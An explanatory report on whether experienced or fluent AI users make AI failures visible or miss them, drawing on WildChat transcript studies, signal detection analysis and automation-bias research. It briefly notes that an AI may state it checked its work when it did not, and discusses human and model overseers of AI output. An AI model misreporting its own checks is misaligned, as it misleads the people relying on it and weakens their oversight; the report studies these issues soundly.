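# Do experienced AI users make AI failures more visible or miss them?

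## What counts as a skilled user, a failure and a visible failure

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write text and code, analyse data and give advice, and some of what they produce is wrong. The person who asked for the work usually has to catch the mistakes. People who use these systems a lot might catch more of them, since they know the tools and have seen them go wrong before. But they might just as plausibly catch fewer, because they have come to trust the systems and stopped checking their output.

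In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals (designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists) the same AI agent and the same half-hour task, a former hiring exercise at a large American software company. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will quit. The dataset has no column that records who quit, and the written brief warned of this. Unless the user intervenes, the agent makes up such a column from the other columns and then predicts it from those same columns. The resulting accuracy of 0.90 or more is meaningless. Data scientists call this mistake label leakage, and 11 of the 20 submitted notebooks contained it.

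Suppose two users see that 0.90. One is pleased and hands in the notebook. The other asks the agent where the column of leavers came from, reads the reply and tells it to start again. Both met the same failure, but only the second left a trace of it in the log. Does experience with AI make people more like the first user or the second?

In a study of 20 people, Ma and colleagues found that experts scrutinised the agent's work more, while novices delegated more. Because the sample was small, they treat this only as a source of hypotheses. The experts' expertise was in data science, so the question about experience with AI remains open.

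### Three meanings of "expert"

Other researchers use the same word, or a similar one, for different people. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, a study of ChatGPT transcripts, Potts and Sudhof (2026) use "experts" to mean people who are good at working with a chatbot. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, uses "more experienced users" in its March *Economic Index* report to mean people who opened their accounts earlier. The three sets of findings are therefore about different groups of people.

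Tenure is how long, or for how many sessions, a person has used an AI product. It is the easiest of the three to measure, because the provider has the sign-up date. Anthropic sets the threshold at six months. Its study of Claude Code, a programming agent, counts sessions instead, and The Decoder's report on that study compares newcomers with people who have had about 750 sessions. A sign-up date is a crude measure, since someone who opened an account a year ago and has barely used it still counts as a long-standing user. Anthropic also warns that early adopters selected themselves (many may be programmers) and that people who signed up a year ago and then gave up on Claude do not appear in the data. A group of long-standing users can therefore look skilled even if none of them has learned anything from using the product.

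AI fluency is skill in working with AI systems, and researchers usually judge it from behaviour. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) starts from a framework of 24 behaviours by Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, which includes refining a request over several turns, questioning the model's reasoning and pointing out missing context. Potts and Sudhof similarly have a language model read each transcript, look for 17 fluent and 7 unfluent behaviours, and rate the user's fluency on a four-level scale from minimal to high. The model also labels the conversation as augmentative if the user works through the task with the AI, or delegative if the user hands the task over and accepts the result.

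Their fluency grade applies to a single conversation, though, and the users are anonymous, so the same person could be graded fluent in one conversation and unfluent in another. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because a user who objects to a bad answer shows fluency and makes the failure visible in the same message.

People's ratings of their own AI skill seem to measure something other than that skill, though they are simpler to collect than test results. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, puts the correlation between self-rated and tested skill at 0.055, with an interval that includes zero. This evidence is limited to three correlations from one research programme, but it doesn't support replacing tests with self-ratings. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skill predicted neither how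 they managed their use of a chatbot in a science task nor how well they did in it.

Subject knowledge is competence in the task's field. Potts and Sudhof state that they do not measure it. Ma and colleagues survey it separately from skill in using AI, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) also treats the two as distinct factors.

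Subject knowledge is also narrower than a job title or a degree suggests. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had studied nutrition in college and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide can replace chloride, and used sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He knew enough about nutrition to think of the experiment but didn't know what bromide does to people.

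A person can have tenure, fluency or subject knowledge without the other two. A man who has asked a chatbot for recipes and football scores every day for two years, and has never questioned an answer, has tenure but little of the others. A law student in her first week with a chatbot is already fluent if she makes it spell out its assumptions and rewords her request until the answer fits, but she still can't tell a right drug dose from a wrong one. A toxicologist who has never used a chatbot would have known enough to question the word "bromide".

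### Failure, and who can see it

In this report, a failure is AI output that is wrong, off target or inadequate for what the user wanted. A competent answer to a question the user did not ask is a failure, even if it contains no false statements.

Researchers who plant an error in an experiment know it is there, but in real conversations someone has to judge whether the AI failed. Potts and Sudhof (2026) use language models to do this in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. Their data come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users got free access in return for releasing their chats. Three models first tag each transcript with signals, such as a factual error by the AI or a correction by the user, and a final model then classifies the conversation from a summary of the tags alone. Two models given the same summaries agreed on 94% of the labels. Agreement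 on the factual-error tag itself was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 94% therefore mostly reflects how consistently the models classify a given set of tags, and the tags themselves are less reliable than the classification.

The classification has four values: no failure, visible, invisible and mixed. A failure is visible if the user reacts to it in the conversation by complaining, correcting the AI, repeating the original request or asking pointedly what the AI meant. It is invisible if the user gives no such sign. A conversation is mixed if it contains both kinds, for instance if the user corrects a wrong date but doesn't react to the AI dropping one of their requirements without saying so.

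Potts and Sudhof define "invisible" in two slightly different ways. In the body of the paper, it means that the user "gave no overt indication" of a problem. Their instructions to the annotating model are stricter and say that the user "did not catch it or react to it" and leaves with a false sense of success. A reader of the transcript can establish only the first of these, so the weaker definition is the better one to use. Under it, an invisible failure is one that the user did not visibly react to, whether or not they noticed it.

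A user who doesn't complain may have believed the answer, seen that it was useless and closed the window (which Potts and Sudhof call a walkaway), or fixed the mistake by hand in another program. In their sample, 63% of conversations consist of a single request and its reply, so they can't include a complaint about the answer. This partly explains why 79% of failures were invisible overall, compared with 50% in longer conversations.

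Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* has the same limitation. Only 11 of the 24 behaviours in its framework can show up in a chat, because the rest happen elsewhere. Even some of those 11 may go unseen, since people can check a claim against what they already know, run the code, or send the draft to a colleague without mentioning it in the conversation.

How a study defines failure can greatly affect its results. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026 and found friction, meaning points where the collaboration goes awry, in about half of them. Users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, whereas in another study they let 79% of failures pass without comment. These figures can both be true, even setting aside the newer models and different product in Shao and colleagues' study.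 An error that the user passes over may cause no friction for a classifier to find, so the first figure covers only trouble that had already surfaced, while the second covers all the failures that a model could identify afterwards. Shao and colleagues also point out that users may edit the output after the session, which logs would not capture.

Some AI failures are discovered outside the chat that produced them. Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a $290,000 report to the government that cited nonexistent academic papers and attributed a made-up quotation to a court judgment, Fortune (2025) reported. The firm later acknowledged using Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system, to help write the report, according to a Fortune (2025) article published the following month. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, raised the alarm after finding more than a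 dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, Accounting Times reports. Rudge knew the subject but took no part in producing the report, so his objection would not be in Deloitte's chat logs.

The doctors in the bromide case never had access to the man's chat log, so what he read is unknown. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question themselves, the reply included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

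### From failure to correction

Before a user can get a failure put right, a number of things have to happen in order. The AI fails, the user checks the output, the user notices the fault, the user says so, and then somebody (usually the AI, on its next attempt) fixes it. The chain can break at any link. For the links that depend on the user, one can write:

$$\text{share of failures surfaced} = P(\text{check}) \times P(\text{notice} \mid \text{check}) \times P(\text{say} \mid \text{notice})$$

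The vertical bar means "given that", and all three probabilities refer to occasions when the AI has failed. "Check" includes a casual glance that happens to land on the error, because otherwise a user could notice an error without having checked. The formula is a way to identify which link a given study has measured, and nobody has fitted it to data as a model.

The table illustrates why that matters with invented numbers. "Caught" is the share of failures that the user notices, and "surfaced" is the share that the user also mentions in the conversation.

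| User | Checks | Notices, if checking | Says so, if noticing | Caught | Surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent with AI, new to the subject | 80% | 30% | 90% | 24% | 21.6% |
| Knows the subject, seldom checks | 30% | 80% | 90% | 24% | 21.6% |
| Knows the subject, fixes mistakes alone | 80% | 80% | 20% | 64% | 12.8% |

The first two users would have the same number of visible failures, but they need different help. A reminder to check could help the second user a lot but the first very little, because the first already checks most things and cannot see what is wrong with them. The third user catches far more failures than either, but would rank last if judged by the transcripts.

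As a first guess, AI fluency seems to help people check an AI's output and speak up about faults, while subject knowledge helps them notice the faults. But these steps are not independent. A person who checks only what already looks odd will find a fault in much of what they check, and that high rate is weak evidence of how they would do with the rest. The effect of tenure is less clear. Years of use might teach people where an AI tends to go wrong, or might increase automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

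The share of failures that are visible is also different from the number that are visible. Someone who brings harder tasks to an AI gives it more chances to fail, and can end up with more visible and more invisible failures than a person who only asks for recipes. A user's objection doesn't guarantee that the AI will fix the failure. Potts and Sudhof call a conversation a "death spiral" when the user keeps correcting the AI and it keeps returning much the same output.

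### Who relies on the user's reaction

According to Potts and Sudhof in *Invisible Failures*, product teams generally track completion rates, response times and satisfaction scores, and also read individual conversations. A monitoring system that depended on complaints and corrections would have caught 12% of the failures in their WildChat sample, and those would have been a skewed selection. If fluent users do most of the complaining, a provider learns mainly about the faults they run into in the sort of work they do, and hears least from people who cannot tell that anything went wrong.

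Many safeguards also depend on a competent person checking the output. In its terms of use, OpenAI tells people not to rely on output as a "sole source", according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. For ChatGPT for Healthcare, Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes the company as saying that users should also always verify the information and exercise "independent professional judgment". A doctor can do that, but the man who took sodium bromide had no professional judgment about toxicology to exercise, and a general instruction to check would not have given him any.

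AI agents carry out steps such as running commands or changing files, and the usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve each step. Ma and colleagues note that agent products make it increasingly easy to waive these approvals. The setting that waives them, called auto-approve, removes a check, but how much protection is lost depends on the user. Someone who cannot tell a harmful command from a harmless one may approve every step by hand without stopping any harmful ones.

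## Two accounts of the skilled user as overseer

Two accounts describe how long experience with AI affects a person's oversight of it. According to the pushback account, heavy users challenge AI more, which makes its failures more visible. According to the missed-error account, heavy users trust AI more, check it less and ask it for things they cannot judge. Each account combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

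*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to pick and train people. Neither account is about oversight in this formal sense. Few chatbot users have been appointed to oversee the AI, but often nobody else looks at its output. The paper also lists what successful error detection depends on: the errors must be detectable, the overseer must be able to identify them, and the available interventions must work. The two accounts disagree mostly about whether long use of AI makes a person better at identifying errors.

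### How practice could make a better overseer

The pushback account assumes that practice teaches people where AI goes wrong. After a year with a chatbot, a person has probably met an invented reference, a summary that left out the main point, and a program that ran but did the wrong thing. Bainbridge (1983) gives some reason to believe that practice teaches this in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the people who supervise automated industrial plants. She writes that an operator's knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback about whether that knowledge worked. She adds that people taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it.

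But users get feedback only on the failures they discover. Someone who clicks on a made-up link finds out at once, while someone who relies on a wrong reading of tenancy law may find out two years later, in a dispute with the landlord, or never. Practice should therefore teach people about errors that are easy to discover, and it could leave them overconfident about the rest. AI companies also keep replacing their models, so a lesson learned on one may not hold for the next.

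Skilled users must then stay engaged. Potts and Sudhof call what good users do "specific and learnable". Knowing that AI makes mistakes isn't enough to produce this behaviour, which is a habit and takes time on every occasion. Potts and Sudhof accept that even expert users can slip into taking whatever the AI gives them.

The next premise, that engagement exposes errors, is weaker than it looks. A user can revise the tone of a grant application with a chatbot ten times and never look at the budget. Bainbridge describes a similar problem in industrial plants, where operators had to log readings to keep them attentive. People can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

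Engaged users can catch some kinds of error more easily than others. They know what they asked for, so they can notice when the AI answers a different question, drops a requirement or contradicts itself, even in a field they know nothing about. To catch a confident factual error, they need subject knowledge, a source to compare the answer with, or luck. The pushback account is therefore most convincing for misunderstandings between user and AI, and much less convincing for factual errors such as wrong drug doses.

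Finally, the user has to correct the failure. Gaube and colleagues point out that to intervene, a person must understand that action is needed and have enough control to take it. A chatbot user can always type "that's wrong", but has little control over an AI stuck in a cycle of worsening errors.

### How practice could make a worse one

The missed-error account has three mechanisms, and they work on different parts of the chain from failure to correction.

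The first is trust, because users have less and less reason to check a system that keeps getting things right. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring automatic controls effectively after the controls had worked acceptably for a long time. She also cites vigilance experiments from around 1950, in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it.

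However, checking less can be sensible. Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds half of all faults. If one answer in five is faulty, the user finds one fault for every 50 minutes of checking. If the AI improves until only one answer in twenty is faulty, finding each fault takes 200 minutes. A user who then checks less is responding sensibly to the evidence, but will still miss a larger share of the remaining faults. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a similar trade-off for people who take advice from an AI. Accepting more advice makes people more accurate overall if the AI is better than they are at the task, and can make them less accurate if it is worse.

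Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency (monitoring an automated system too little) and automation bias (missing problems that the system does not flag, and acting on its wrong recommendations). Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

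The review is evidence against the idea that practice eliminates overtrust. But it doesn't establish that experienced people overtrust *more*, which the missed-error account requires. It also appeared 12 years before ChatGPT, so the experts it covered had no experience with chatbots. In the vigilance experiments, people watched a display for long periods while little happened, whereas a chatbot user asks for each answer and has something new to read every minute or so. The experiments seem more relevant to a programmer who sets an agent to auto-approve and answers email while it works.

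The second mechanism is polish, because an AI system writes its wrong answers in the same competent prose as its right ones. A reference to a paper that does not exist looks just like a real one. Bainbridge noticed a related problem in industrial plants, where an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault and can hide it until it is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but the failures of language models are often not obvious.

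But polish could fool anybody, which doesn't explain why it would fool skilled users more. Potts and Sudhof suggest that it fools them less. They think people assume that a system this fluent will share their understanding of the context, and that experts quickly learn it does not. They make this point in passing and don't test it. Polish would hurt skilled users in particular only if they got more of it. They may, since they are the ones who ask for sources, a professional format and a final self-check, and an AI's statement that it checked its work is reassuring even if it didn't.

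The third mechanism is ambition. As people get better at using AI, they may give it work that they can't do or judge themselves. For example, a marketing manager who used to ask for slogans might now ask for a regression analysis. She may know as much about marketing as before and more about using AI, but neither kind of knowledge would help her notice that the model had treated one customer's repeated purchases as independent observations.

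In Bainbridge's version of this problem, a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company automated those decisions because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no good basis for judging that either. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) raises the same objection to human oversight of AI, since people build many AI systems to make better decisions than human experts do.

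Scalable oversight is AI safety researchers' term for the general problem of supervising a system that knows more about the task than its human supervisors do. One proposal is debate, in which a second AI system searches the first one's answer for flaws and a human judges the argument. There would be little reason to use debate if judges could make up for missing knowledge by paying closer attention.

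A good reply to the ambition argument is that checking is often easier than doing. Most people can verify a finished sudoku that they couldn't have solved, and someone who can't program can still see whether a web page loads. Skilled users might learn to choose tasks they can check, or to ask for results in a form they can test. But much of what people want from AI, such as a diagnosis, a contract or a statistical analysis, can't be checked so easily. For example, a contract with a bad clause can look fine until somebody relies on the clause.

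Long use of AI may also weaken subject knowledge. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. A programmer who wrote code by hand for ten years before using an AI agent could be like those former operators. One who has used agents from the beginning may be just as skilled with AI but have a much poorer sense of what good code looks like.

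### Seeing a fault and being ready to object

A person who objects to AI output more often than before may have become better at spotting faults, or may just object more readily. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to distinguish these possibilities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell faulty output from sound output. The threshold, which they call response bias, is how much evidence of a fault the person needs before reporting one.

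Measuring them takes two numbers. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of faulty outputs that the person objects to, and the false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of sound outputs that the person objects to. The usual formulas, which Benk and Miller (2026) use in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, are

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Here $d'$ is sensitivity and $c$ is the threshold. $Z$ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A low or negative $c$ means that the person objects readily. (The sign depends on what a researcher counts as a "yes". In *Beyond AI advice*, a negative value describes someone who readily *accepts* what the AI proposes.)

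The table below uses invented numbers to show one user at the start and two ways that user might change. The last two columns assume 100 outputs, 20 of them faulty.

| User | Objects to faulty output | Objects to sound output | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Threshold ($c$) | Objections | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 23 | 44% |
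| After growing more suspicious | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 57 | 30% |
| After learning to spot faults | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 30 | 57% |

Either change raises the catch rate from 50% to 84%. The suspicious user objects almost twice as often as the one who learned something, but is no better than before at telling good output from bad. Anyone who counted only objections would pick the suspicious user as the most skilled. That user's 40 mistaken objections also waste time, and an AI that gives way to them may make correct work incorrect.

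Experience could raise or lower a user's sensitivity to errors, and likewise their threshold for objecting. Familiarity with the usual failures should raise sensitivity, while harder tasks and fading subject knowledge should lower it. A long run of good answers would raise the threshold, so the user would object less often to right and wrong answers alike. One embarrassing mistake in front of a client might lower it for months.

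In Benk and Miller's experiment, 290 non-specialists judged over 20 trials whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Sensitivity improved in all groups between the first ten trials and the last ten, but the threshold fell only for participants who saw the AI's recommendation, alone or with an explanation. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their threshold was no different.

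Benk and Miller infer that experts are just as susceptible as novices to the shift caused by recommendations. I think this stretches their result, because knowledge could affect how far a recommendation moves the threshold without affecting the average threshold. Their threshold also concerns how readily people say a theme is present, not how readily they object to an AI.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that overseers objected more without detecting more errors, but these overseers were five language models, not people. Each model had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models were always shown the review that revealed the problem. The study varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its work. The models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations with or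 without such a claim, so detection had almost no room to improve. Wrongful rejections rose with the length of the claimed checks, from 58% to 96% of the correct recommendations in the most susceptible model, but barely changed in two of the five models.

This counts against the polish mechanism, because a show of diligence made some overseers more suspicious. People may well react differently. The overseers could also always see the disconfirming evidence, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an overseer lacks the knowledge to recognise a fault.

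Signal detection measures can also understate the skill of users who don't check every output. If the user in the table's last row, who has a sensitivity of 2, now checks only 30% of outputs, chosen at random, the hit rate drops to about 25% and the false-alarm rate to about 5%. These rates give a sensitivity of about 1 and a threshold of about 1.2. The measured sensitivity has halved, although the user is still just as good at spotting faults in the outputs they check. A low score can therefore mean that someone can't see the faults or that they didn't look, and a researcher needs a separate record of checking to know which.

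### Surfacing more and leaving more behind

Even a user who is better at every step that depends on effort can leave more failures undiscovered. Suppose that user A, a casual user, meets 20 failures in a month, checks the output in 30% of those cases, notices half of the faults in what she checks, and reports 80% of what she notices. User B is fluent with AI and takes on harder work. He meets 50 failures, checks 70%, notices 40% of the faults in what he checks, and reports 95% of those. The numbers of failures that they surface are

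$$\text{A: } 20 \times 0.30 \times 0.50 \times 0.80 = 2.4$$

$$\text{B: } 50 \times 0.70 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 = 13.3$$

B surfaces 27% of his failures and A only 12% of hers. But B leaves 36.7 failures unsurfaced, and A leaves 17.6.

The difference comes from the work B chooses. If he took on A's tasks, met her 20 failures and noticed half of the faults in what he checked, he would surface 6.7 and leave 13.3, which is better than A on both counts. On his own tasks, he would still leave 31 failures even if he checked everything, compared with A's 17.6. To match her at his present rate of checking, he would have to notice 97% of the faults in what he checks, which probably means knowing the subject very well or getting help from someone who does.

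Whether B is the better overseer depends on the purpose of the comparison. A teacher judging B's habits should look at the share. The 36.7 failures, and how serious they are, matter more to a client who relies on B's work. B may also get far more useful work done than A, which neither figure measures. A company that learns about failures only from complaints would get 85% of its reports from B.

### What each account predicts

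The fairest comparison is between people with the same subject knowledge but different experience with AI. Even then, the pushback rate alone is weak evidence, because it rises with suspicion and the number of failures as well as with skill. Planted errors are more informative, but an experiment that gives everyone the same task can't show the effect of ambition. People who know they are being tested may also check more than usual, which would hide the effect of trust.

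A change in false objections is informative only alongside the catch rate. If both fall, this suggests that people object less or have stopped checking. If false objections fall while the catch rate rises, people have become better at telling good output from bad.

| What a study could measure | Pushback account: with more AI experience | Missed-error account: with more AI experience |
|---|---|---|
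| Pushback rate | Rises, because users stay engaged and question more | Falls as trust grows, though harder tasks may produce enough obvious failures to keep it up |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Rises, most clearly for errors that take no subject knowledge to spot | Stays flat or falls, most clearly when users are free to skip checking |
| False objections | Stay flat or fall if practice improves sensitivity; rise if it only makes users more suspicious | Fall, because users object less to sound and faulty output alike |
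| Effect of task difficulty | Experienced users keep their advantage on hard tasks | The advantage shrinks or disappears once tasks exceed users' subject knowledge, and the number of unnoticed failures grows |

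## Fluent users and visible failures in ChatGPT transcripts

Potts and Sudhof's two 2026 studies of ChatGPT conversations provide the most direct evidence for the pushback account. In the first, they sorted the failures in 100,000 conversations by whether the user reacted to them. In the second, they graded users' AI fluency in about 27,000 conversations and found that fluent users run into more failures than other users but react to a much larger share of them. Some of their numbers also support the missed-error account.

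### Who talked to the chatbot

Both studies use WildChat, a collection of conversations with two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) put the chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, and visitors didn't need an account. The first version of the collection has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, and GPT-3.5 handled 76% of them. In a sample of 1,000, about 62% of the requests were for help with writing, often creative writing, while 7% were about code and 6% were factual questions. Whether a short story contains a mistake is often a matter of taste, so many of these conversations don't have clear-cut errors such as a wrong drug dose.

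WildChat users are not typical chatbot users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that people who find a chatbot on Hugging Face are probably more technically literate than average, and that free access without a login may have attracted people from countries where ChatGPT is banned. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat requests most resembled those of Copilot's most active users.

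In WildChat's later traffic, Hicke and Tomlinson found large spikes of prompts built from identical templates for jobs such as translation, which suggests that programs were sending them. To avoid most of this traffic, they left out everything from September 2024 onwards. Potts and Sudhof's fluency study sampled 1,000 English-language conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025, so 11 of its 27 months fall in the period that Hicke and Tomlinson left out. Scripted prompts wouldn't include complaints about bad translations, and a rater would probably give them the lowest fluency grade. Part of the difference between fluent and unfluent users could therefore come from comparing people with scripts.

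### Failures without a complaint

In the first study, 79% of failures were invisible, compared with 50% in conversations with more than one request. Only 9% were mixed. If every failure in a single-request conversation was invisible, these shares imply that about 58% of all failures happened in conversations where the user never wrote again. When users did write again, they reacted openly to at least one failure in half of the failed conversations.

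Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types. The last column below describes what a user would need to catch each type, which is an interpretation and not part of their scheme.

| Type | What happens | What would help a user catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The AI states something false with unwarranted certainty, and the user accepts it | Subject knowledge, or a source to check against |
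| Silent mismatch | The AI gives a plausible answer to a different request | Comparing the answer with the request |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to the user's goal | Keeping the goal in mind |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it | Remembering or rereading the earlier statement |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the AI keeps giving much the same output | Usually nothing, since the repetition is obvious |
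| Walkaway | The user leaves with the goal unmet and without objecting | Unknown, since the user may have noticed |
| Partial recovery | The user or the AI finds a problem, but the correction is incomplete | Checking the corrected version |
| Mystery failure | The user doesn't reach the goal, and no other type explains why | Unknown |

In an earlier version of the first study, drift was the most common type, and both drift and the confidence trap were more common than visible failures.

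One conversation shows how hard it is to infer what a user noticed. The user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT named Baltimore. The user asked for the number and was told that Baltimore had 348 homicides, then asked about Chicago and was told 492. When the user asked again which city had the most homicides, ChatGPT answered Chicago without mentioning its earlier answer. The annotating model labelled this a contradiction unravel and a confidence trap, which is defined as an error that the user accepts without challenge. But asking for Chicago's number looks a lot like a check, and it exposed the mistake. The user may well have caught the error without saying so.

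It can also be unclear whether the AI failed. A teacher asked for 75 words of directions for running the first meeting of a school's professional learning community. The reply was too long, which is a clear failure. The annotating model also flagged the directions as generic and flagged the AI for not asking about the grade level or subject, but the teacher may have wanted generic directions.

### How well the annotating models agree

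The 94% agreement mentioned earlier is for models that classified conversations from a list of tags. When the models read the transcripts instead, agreement fell to 86%. Both percentages are averages over four yes-or-no questions: whether a conversation's failures are invisible, visible, mixed or absent. Two models that give a conversation different labels still agree on two of the four questions. The published figures therefore imply that the models gave the same label to about 88% of conversations when using tags and a little over 70% when reading transcripts.

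The models agreed more on what the user did than on what the AI did wrong. Kappa was 0.70 for the tag that records a user correcting the AI, 0.46 for false confidence, and only 0.20 for the tag that marks an unstated assumption by the AI. Visible failures are therefore probably easier to measure than invisible ones. Walkaways were especially difficult to identify, and two models reading the transcripts agreed only 49% of the time on whether a conversation was one.

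People find such judgements difficult too. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether a chatbot had completed the user's main task by the end of the conversation. The two judges agreed on 62% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.25. Their question differed from the one in the WildChat studies, but their disagreement suggests that there is often no obvious right answer for a model to find.

In the earlier version of the first study, Claude Opus 4.6 also re-examined about 1,040 conversations that another model had tagged as failures. It confirmed 93% of them and rated another 2% plausible. This checks for false alarms but does not measure how many failures the first model missed. The two language models may also share blind spots.

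### Failures by fluency level

In the fluency study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each conversation's fluency as minimal, low, moderate or high, based on the fluent and unfluent behaviours described earlier, and had to support each behaviour with a quotation or paraphrase. Refining a request over several turns was highly characteristic of the top group and almost absent from the bottom groups, where passive acceptance was the strongest sign. Potts and Sudhof report that 93% of high-fluency conversations were augmentative, compared with under 1% of minimal-fluency conversations. They see this as a conceptual replication of Anthropic's work on fluency.

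The annotated sample had 26,958 conversations, but Potts and Sudhof removed two unusual groups from their main analysis: 4,335 conversations built on a prompt for the image generator Midjourney that went viral in 2023, and 1,654 that seem to have come from a bot in a chat group for the game Blockman Go. Of the remaining 20,969 conversations, 6,917 (33%) contained a failure.

Sonnet rated 98% of the Midjourney conversations as moderately fluent, although their users had adopted a prompting recipe that was circulating online. Because the grade is based on the text of a conversation, it can overstate the fluency of a person who pastes in a prompt written by someone more skilled.

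In the main sample, 24% of minimal-fluency conversations and 64% of high-fluency ones contained a failure. In the minimal group, 85.6% of failures were invisible and 12% were visible. In the high group, 22.1% were invisible and 59% were visible. The remaining failures, about 2% in the minimal group and 19% in the high group, must be mixed.

Potts and Sudhof mostly compare shares of failures. Multiplying those shares by the failure rates gives the number of conversations of each kind, which they do not report:

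| Per 100 conversations | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| No failure found | 76 | 36 |
| Visible failure only | 2.9 | 37.8 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Invisible failure only | 20.5 | 14.1 |
| **Any failure the user reacted to** | **3.5** | **49.9** |
| **Any failure the user did not react to** | **21.1** | **26.2** |

Wholly invisible failures are less common among fluent users, at 14.1 per 100 conversations compared with 20.5. But mixed conversations also contain a failure the user didn't react to, and Potts and Sudhof treat them that way, assigning the invisible failure types to both mixed and invisible conversations. When mixed conversations are included, fluent users have more conversations with a failure they didn't react to.

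Both accounts are therefore partly right about these users. Fluent users react to at least one failure in 78% of their conversations that go wrong, compared with about 14% for the least fluent. But fluent users also leave at least one failure unanswered slightly more often, because so many more of their conversations go wrong. The table counts conversations, not individual failures, so a conversation in which a fluent user corrects one error and leaves four others unanswered appears only once, in the mixed row.

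I wouldn't put much weight on the exact gap between 21.1 and 26.2. Potts and Sudhof say very few conversations were high-fluency, so the right-hand column comes from a small group. The models also agreed least on the mixed label when they worked from tags, with a kappa of 0.63. If an annotator finds the error that the user corrected but misses a second, unanswered one, a mixed conversation ends up in the visible row. That would understate unanswered failures in both groups, but more so in the fluent group, which has many more visible failures.

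### Harder tasks

Fluent users fail more often partly because they attempt harder tasks. Task complexity averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale in high-fluency conversations and 1.5 in minimal-fluency ones. Potts and Sudhof say that fluent users are also more successful at complex tasks, citing the greater complexity of the tasks in their successful conversations. But fluent users' successes would be more complex on average even if they were no better at complex tasks, because they attempt more of them. Testing the claim requires comparing success rates on equally hard tasks.

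A regression comes closer to that comparison by holding task complexity, the number of turns and the number of fluent behaviours constant, and by allowing for differences between domains such as software and creative writing. A conversation counts as a success if the annotating models found no failure in it. Each step up in fluency raises the odds of success by about 12%, while each extra point of complexity lowers them by about 40%. Going from minimal to high fluency therefore raises the odds by about 40%, but the 1.6-point difference in average complexity lowers them by about 56%. Fluency seems to help, but not enough to offset the greater complexity of fluent users' tasks.

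Potts and Sudhof fitted a second regression to the 6,917 failures, to see what predicts whether a failure is visible:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.376 + 0.691F - 0.463C + 0.131T + 0.071B + u$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a failure is visible, $F$ is the fluency grade from 1 to 4, $C$ is task complexity from 1 to 5, $T$ is the number of turns, $B$ is the number of fluent behaviours and $u$ is an adjustment for the domain. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so a coefficient has to be exponentiated to give its effect on the odds. For fluency, $e^{0.691}$ is about 2, so each step up in fluency roughly doubles the odds that a failure is visible. The probability rises by a smaller factor, for example from 12% to about 21% after one step.

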